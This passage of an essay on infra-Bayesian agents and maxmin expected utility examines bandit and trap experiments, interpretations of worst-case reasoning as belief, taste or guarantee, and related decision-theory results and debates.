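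The infra-Bayesian agent also keeps pulling the second arm no matter how often the first would have given more reward. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent switched. If the first arm always gave a reward of 0.7 and the second 0.4, the agent would fall 3,000 behind in 10,000 steps. Exp3 would fall at most about 312 behind the better arm on average, and its guarantee also holds against an adversary. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't learn here because its only hypothesis lets the probabilities change at every step.

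The other problem has a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If the world is risky rather than safe, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is the 0.7 arm, but no prior over whether the world is safe or risky. In the table, regret is the expected shortfall against an agent that knows the true world, and the Bayesian agents always pull the arm they currently think best.

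| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian who thinks 99% are risky | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian who thinks 1% are risky | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian who thinks 1% are risky | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than the badly mistaken Bayesian, but no better than a Bayesian with the right prior. Making the mistaken Bayesian explore, by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from its current beliefs, reduced its median regret only to 595.2.

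The results fit runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of disaster. Such a pull yields 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average, 9.6 less than the safe arm's 0.3, so a median regret of 9.6 corresponds to a single pull of the trapped arm. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a median of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100. Soares's question about why the agent isn't rich is about this kind of loss.

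By the same figures, a Bayesian that knows which arm gives a reward more often will choose that arm, and risk the trap, only if it assigns a risky world a probability of 4% or less. A Bayesian that thought safe and risky worlds equally likely would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The Bayesian that did badly had assigned a risky world a probability of 1%, although the world was risky 99% of the time.

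Aryal and colleagues describe the agent as a proof of concept. It handles only small sets of hypotheses and finitely many outcomes, its actions don't affect the situation it faces next, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps.

The trap experiment also leaves Kosoy's main reply untested, because the agent had no prior weight on a separate hypothesis that the world was safe. Suppose it had given that hypothesis a weight of 0.97, and 0.03 to the hypothesis that the world might be safe or risky. Once it knew which arm gave a reward more often, that arm would have scored 0.97 × 0.7 − 0.03 × 9.3 = 0.4. The other arm would have scored 0.3, so the agent would have preferred the first. With a weight above 0.04 on the second hypothesis, it would have avoided the first arm, as would a Bayesian who gave a risky world the same probability.

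## What the adversary stands for

Anyone who calls the worst-case rule too pessimistic assumes that its minimum reflects something about the agent, such as what the agent expects or fears. The mathematics alone does not settle whether it does. Suppose a fire service wants to build one station on a straight road, with villages at kilometres 0, 4 and 10. Building at kilometre 5 makes the longest journey as short as possible. This is a minimax problem with no uncertainty and no opponent. Sniedovich uses a similar example, finding the smallest circle around a set of points, to show that a minimax formula describes a choice against an unknown state only if its symbols have the right meaning.

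Decision theorists have interpreted the minimum in maxmin expected utility as a cautious way to act on incomplete evidence, as a preference of the decision maker, and as a way to calculate a guarantee. Wald's remark that it is perhaps not unreasonable to behave as if nature were hostile is consistent with all three interpretations.

### Caution as a way to complete beliefs

An agent's evidence may be too thin to rank two acts, although the agent still has to choose one. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, therefore give the agent two preference relations. A choice is objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right. It is subjectively rational if others cannot convince the agent that it is wrong. ("Objective" here means only that people can agree on the reasons.)

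The objective relation follows a version of Bewley's rule, so it ranks one act at least as high as another only if every prior in the set agrees. The subjective relation ranks all acts. Two axioms connect them:

- Consistency: if the agent can show that one act is at least as good as another, the agent's choices must rank them that way too.
- Caution: if the agent cannot show that an uncertain act is at least as good as a constant act, the agent's choices must rank the constant act at least as high.

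Suppose the evidence puts the probability of some event between 0.2 and 0.8, and compare a bet on the event with a lottery that has a known chance of the same prize. If the lottery's chance is 0.2 or less, the bet is at least as good under every prior, so by Consistency the agent ranks it at least as high. If the chance is any higher, say 0.21, the bet is worse under a prior of 0.2, so by Caution the agent ranks the lottery at least as high as the bet. The bet is therefore worth exactly as much as a 0.2 chance of the prize, which is its lowest expected utility under any of the priors. The same reasoning applies to every act and leads to the maxmin rule.

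This derivation makes the source of the pessimism easier to see than Gilboa and Schmeidler's original axioms do. Uncertainty aversion is no longer assumed but follows from Caution, which Gilboa and colleagues call "a much more demanding assumption" than Consistency. Caution also makes the agent apply the maxmin rule to all the priors the evidence supports. Without it, an agent who keeps Consistency and the 1989 axioms still follows the rule, but may apply it to a smaller set of those priors, even the single prior 0.5.

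Nehring also starts from Bewley's rule, but his set reflects a person's hunches and common sense as well as the evidence. He argues that these nearly always make people's beliefs more specific than the data require. Someone who knows nothing about how an urn was filled may still doubt that all the balls are black. Nehring thinks the set should then exclude that possibility, even though the evidence allows it.

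### Caution as a taste

Two people with the same evidence and the same beliefs may still differ in how much they mind not knowing the odds. In *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004) try to separate the ambiguity a person perceives from their reaction to it, using only the person's choices.

They call one act unambiguously preferred to another if the preference survives mixing both acts with any third act in any proportion. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, a maxmin player unambiguously prefers "black or yellow" to "red", because its expected utility is 2/3 against 1/3 under every prior. The preference for "red" over "black" is not unambiguous, since mixing both with a bet on yellow reverses it. These unambiguous preferences determine a set of priors, which represents the ambiguity the person perceives. As Gilboa and Marinacci explain,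 the person then values each act at

a × lowest expected utility + (1 − a) × highest expected utility,

where a lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from act to act. It measures the person's reaction to ambiguity, and the maxmin rule is the case in which a is always 1.

Gilboa and Marinacci also describe a 2005 model by Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji in which the maxmin rule is the limit of an increasingly strong taste. The person has a probability for each possible prior and values an act at

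−(1/k) × ln(average of exp(−k × expected utility)),

where k measures aversion to ambiguity. Suppose the chance of winning a bet is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the person thinks these equally likely. The bet is worth about 0.46 when k is 1, 0.27 when k is 10, and 0.21 when k is 100. As k grows, the value approaches 0.2, the lowest expected utility. As k shrinks towards zero, it approaches the Bayesian's 0.5.

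In a 2008 model by Thibault Gajdos and colleagues, a person applies the maxmin rule to only part of the set of probability distributions that the evidence allows, and that part is smaller for people who mind ambiguity less.

### Why choices do not separate the two

If someone values a bet on an event and a bet against it both at 0.35, at least four descriptions fit those valuations.

| Probabilities the person considers possible | How the person values a bet | Value of either bet |
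|---|---|---|
| 0.35 to 0.65 | Lowest expected utility | 0.35 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Lowest expected utility, after shrinking the range halfway to its centre | 0.35 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.75 × lowest + 0.25 × highest | 0.35 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.65 × lowest + 0.35 × highest | 0.35 |

The four people still agree when the stakes change. If an act pays x when the event happens and a smaller amount y when it does not, all four value it at 0.35x + 0.65y. If y is larger, they all value it at 0.65x + 0.35y. They therefore make the same choices among all acts that depend only on this event, although the first is certain that the event's probability is at least 0.35 and the last has no idea what it is.

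The same problem arises with a single prior. Gilboa and Marinacci point out that someone who bets on a coin as if heads had probability 0.5 may know that the coin is fair, or may know nothing about the coin and not mind their ignorance.

The method of Ghirardato and colleagues does not distinguish the people in the table either. It uses only their choices, so it assigns all of them the range from 0.35 to 0.65 and complete caution. More generally, Gilboa and Marinacci report a result by Jürgen Eichberger and colleagues that, with finitely many states, if the method finds the same a for every act, then a must be 0 or 1. The method therefore cannot identify someone who always gives weight 0.75 to the lowest value.

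Choices can rule out some other explanations of why a person values both bets at 0.35. In the 2005 model, a person who thinks 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely also does so if k is about 4.06. But if the prize is worth half as much, this person values each bet at about 0.207, while the four people in the table value each at 0.175.

Klibanoff, Mukerji and Seo (2011), in *Relevance and Symmetry*, show how repetition could separate beliefs from tastes. They consider an endless series of experiments that the person regards as interchangeable, such as draws with replacement from one urn. For example, someone who thinks the long-run frequency of black could be 0.2 cares, for at least some acts, what the act pays in that case, while someone certain that the probability of black is at least 0.35 never does. Tastes affect how much the person would give up for a better payoff in that case, but not whether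 the person would give up anything.

In principle, this gives "0.35 to 0.65" and "0.2 to 0.8" different consequences. But nobody can observe an endless series of draws, so the bets are hypothetical. The method also needs a series of similar events, which is missing in many of the cases economists use to motivate sets of priors, such as wars and financial crises.

Nehring makes a broader criticism of inferring beliefs from a theorem like Gilboa and Schmeidler's. He thinks a representation theorem redescribes behaviour compactly but does not explain it. Theorists often choose a formula because it suggests a psychological story, but no formal argument can establish from people's choices alone what they were thinking. The derived set may understate a person's uncertainty, as it does for the last three people in the table, or exaggerate it. For example, someone who thinks an event exactly as likely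 as not could value both bets at 0.35 simply because they dislike betting on events of that kind. Nehring therefore treats beliefs as a separate ingredient of the theory, as Gilboa and colleagues do with their objective relation.

### What people do with more colours

Experiments with more than two colours give some evidence about which formula describes people best. Hill reported that people tend to prefer the known urn when there are two colours and the unknown urn when there are ten. The maxmin rule cannot produce the second preference in someone who regards the ten colours alike. Each colour then has the same lowest probability, which cannot be above 0.1 because the ten lowest probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The rule therefore cannot rank the unknown urn above the known urn, where each colour has a probability of exactly 0.1.

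The last person in the table considers every probability from 0 to 1 possible and values a bet on one colour from the unknown urn at 0.35, however many colours there are. This person therefore prefers the known urn when there are two colours, since that bet is worth 0.5, and the unknown urn when there are ten, since the known bet is then worth 0.1. A fixed mixture of pessimism and optimism fits both preferences, which counts against the minimum as a general description of people's taste.

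In 2009, the economist Mark Machina devised a further set of bets, known as the reflection example. Aurélien Baillon and colleagues showed in 2011 that people's typical preference among these bets contradicts maxmin expected utility and several of its main rivals. They also showed that the mixture, which puts weights on the lowest and highest values, can fit either Ellsberg's example or Machina's, but not both.

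Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people misapply habits they learned from dealing with someone who can manipulate the odds. This explanation needs neither an unusual belief nor an unusual taste. If they are right, the adversary would stand for real opponents from the subjects' past, although the subjects face no opponent when they bet on the urn. The explanation fits the results with two colours better than those with ten, because someone who could foresee a subject's bet could leave that colour out of either urn.

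Nehring thinks calling Ellsberg's choices a mistake would also create a problem for economists who use these models. If the choices are only another anomaly, it is unclear why a model should include them while assuming people are highly rational in every other respect.

### The opponent as a device

This evidence doesn't apply to someone who uses the minimum only to design a decision rule, as Hansen and Sargent do with the worst-case distribution. Appel gave a similar account of Murphy to the reader who feared that an infra-Bayesian agent would burn energy just so its opponent couldn't have it. Appel wrote that Murphy personifies a set of possibilities, any of which might be true, and is not an actual foe. The agent wants the highest lower bound on its utility over that set. Appel described guarding against bad possibilities as ordinary risk aversion.

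This removes the picture of a struggle over resources but does not change the agent's choices. If a hypothesis implies that more energy leads to more harm, more energy lowers the minimum, whatever one calls it.

Shah asked why the rule should take a minimum at all. He suspected that the important feature of infra-Bayesianism might be that it does not average over everything, and that other rules could achieve the same results. In his example, a version of Newcomb's problem, acting against the prediction brings an enormous loss instead of the Nirvana trick's enormous reward, and the agent judges each act by its best case.

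| | Predicted to take one box | Predicted to take both | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | −N | 10 |
| Take both boxes | −N | 1 | 1 |

The agent again takes one box, and Kosoy agreed that the behaviour is the same. Both changes are necessary. If the agent kept the worst-case rule but faced the loss, both acts would have a worst case of −N, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

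Kosoy defended taking the minimum by arguing that only the worst-case rule provides guarantees. If the agent can learn a class of partial hypotheses and cares enough about the distant future, then for any true hypothesis in the class, it eventually gets at least that hypothesis's worst-case value. In the earlier two-arm bandit problem, one arm always paid 0.5 and the other paid between 0.2 and 0.9. An agent that judged arms by their best case would choose the second. It could be sure of averaging no more than 0.9, but it might average only 0.2.

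This answers Shah if the aim is a guarantee, since the best guarantee is by definition the highest minimum, but it gives no reason to prefer a guarantee to, say, a good average. Kosoy added that the maximin form is less restrictive than it looks, citing a theorem she described as unpublished. Suppose a designer has a list of increasingly strict requirements, each setting a minimum expected utility for every environment. The theorem is that, under mild conditions, some infra-Bayesian hypothesis makes maximin equivalent to satisfying the strictest achievable requirement.

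For example, suppose a ferry operator wants an expected utility of at least t in a storm and at least t + 0.3 in calm weather, with t as high as possible. Adding 0.3 to the storm payoffs turns this into an ordinary maximin problem.

| Plan | Calm | Storm | Ordinary minimum | Minimum after adding 0.3 to storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
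| Bold | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The operator picks the middle plan, which meets the requirement up to t = 0.4, while the other two meet it only up to t = 0.3. The added 0.3 is the constant of an a-measure. It expresses what the operator wants from each kind of weather, not how likely a storm is. The example does not prove the general theorem, which outsiders cannot check without a published proof.

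### When a belief and a taste share a formula

Because infradistributions can express almost any requirement, they are harder to interpret as beliefs. Shah also objected that human risk aversion looks quite different from worst-case reasoning. Kosoy replied that infradistributions are equivalent to a broad class of concave rules for valuing payoffs, a fairly general way to represent risk aversion. Appel concluded that one can interpret any such risk aversion as deep uncertainty about the environment combined with a worst-case rule.

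Suppose one agent is sure that a coin is fair but dislikes risk, and values a bet at −ln(average of exp(−payoff)). A bet that pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails is worth about 0.38 to it. A second agent is neutral towards risk but lets Murphy change the coin's probabilities, subject to Hansen and Sargent's penalty with θ = 1. Murphy lowers the chance of heads to about 0.27 and the penalty adds about 0.11, so this agent also values the bet at 0.38. The two agents value every bet on the coin equally, although only the second doubts that the coin is fair.

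How a defender can answer Soares's charge of paranoia depends on what the adversary stands for. If the prior set contains everything the evidence allows, a defender who treats taking the minimum as a response to that evidence must explain why Caution is reasonable. A defender who calls it a taste can answer that the agent has no false belief about nature. But that gives people without the taste no reason to adopt it, and people who have it may still regret paying to avoid free information. Someone who uses the adversary only to calculate a guarantee can also believe that nature is harmless. For that person, Savage's objection is that the guarantee requires too much sacrifice.

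The infra-Bayesian update is also easier to defend as part of a calculation than as a change of belief. It makes little sense for a player's opinion about the balls in Ellsberg's urn to depend on what the bet would have paid if the ball had been yellow. But a player who wants to protect the value of a plan made before the draw has to include that payoff in the calculation, because which urn is worst for the plan depends on all of the plan's payoffs.
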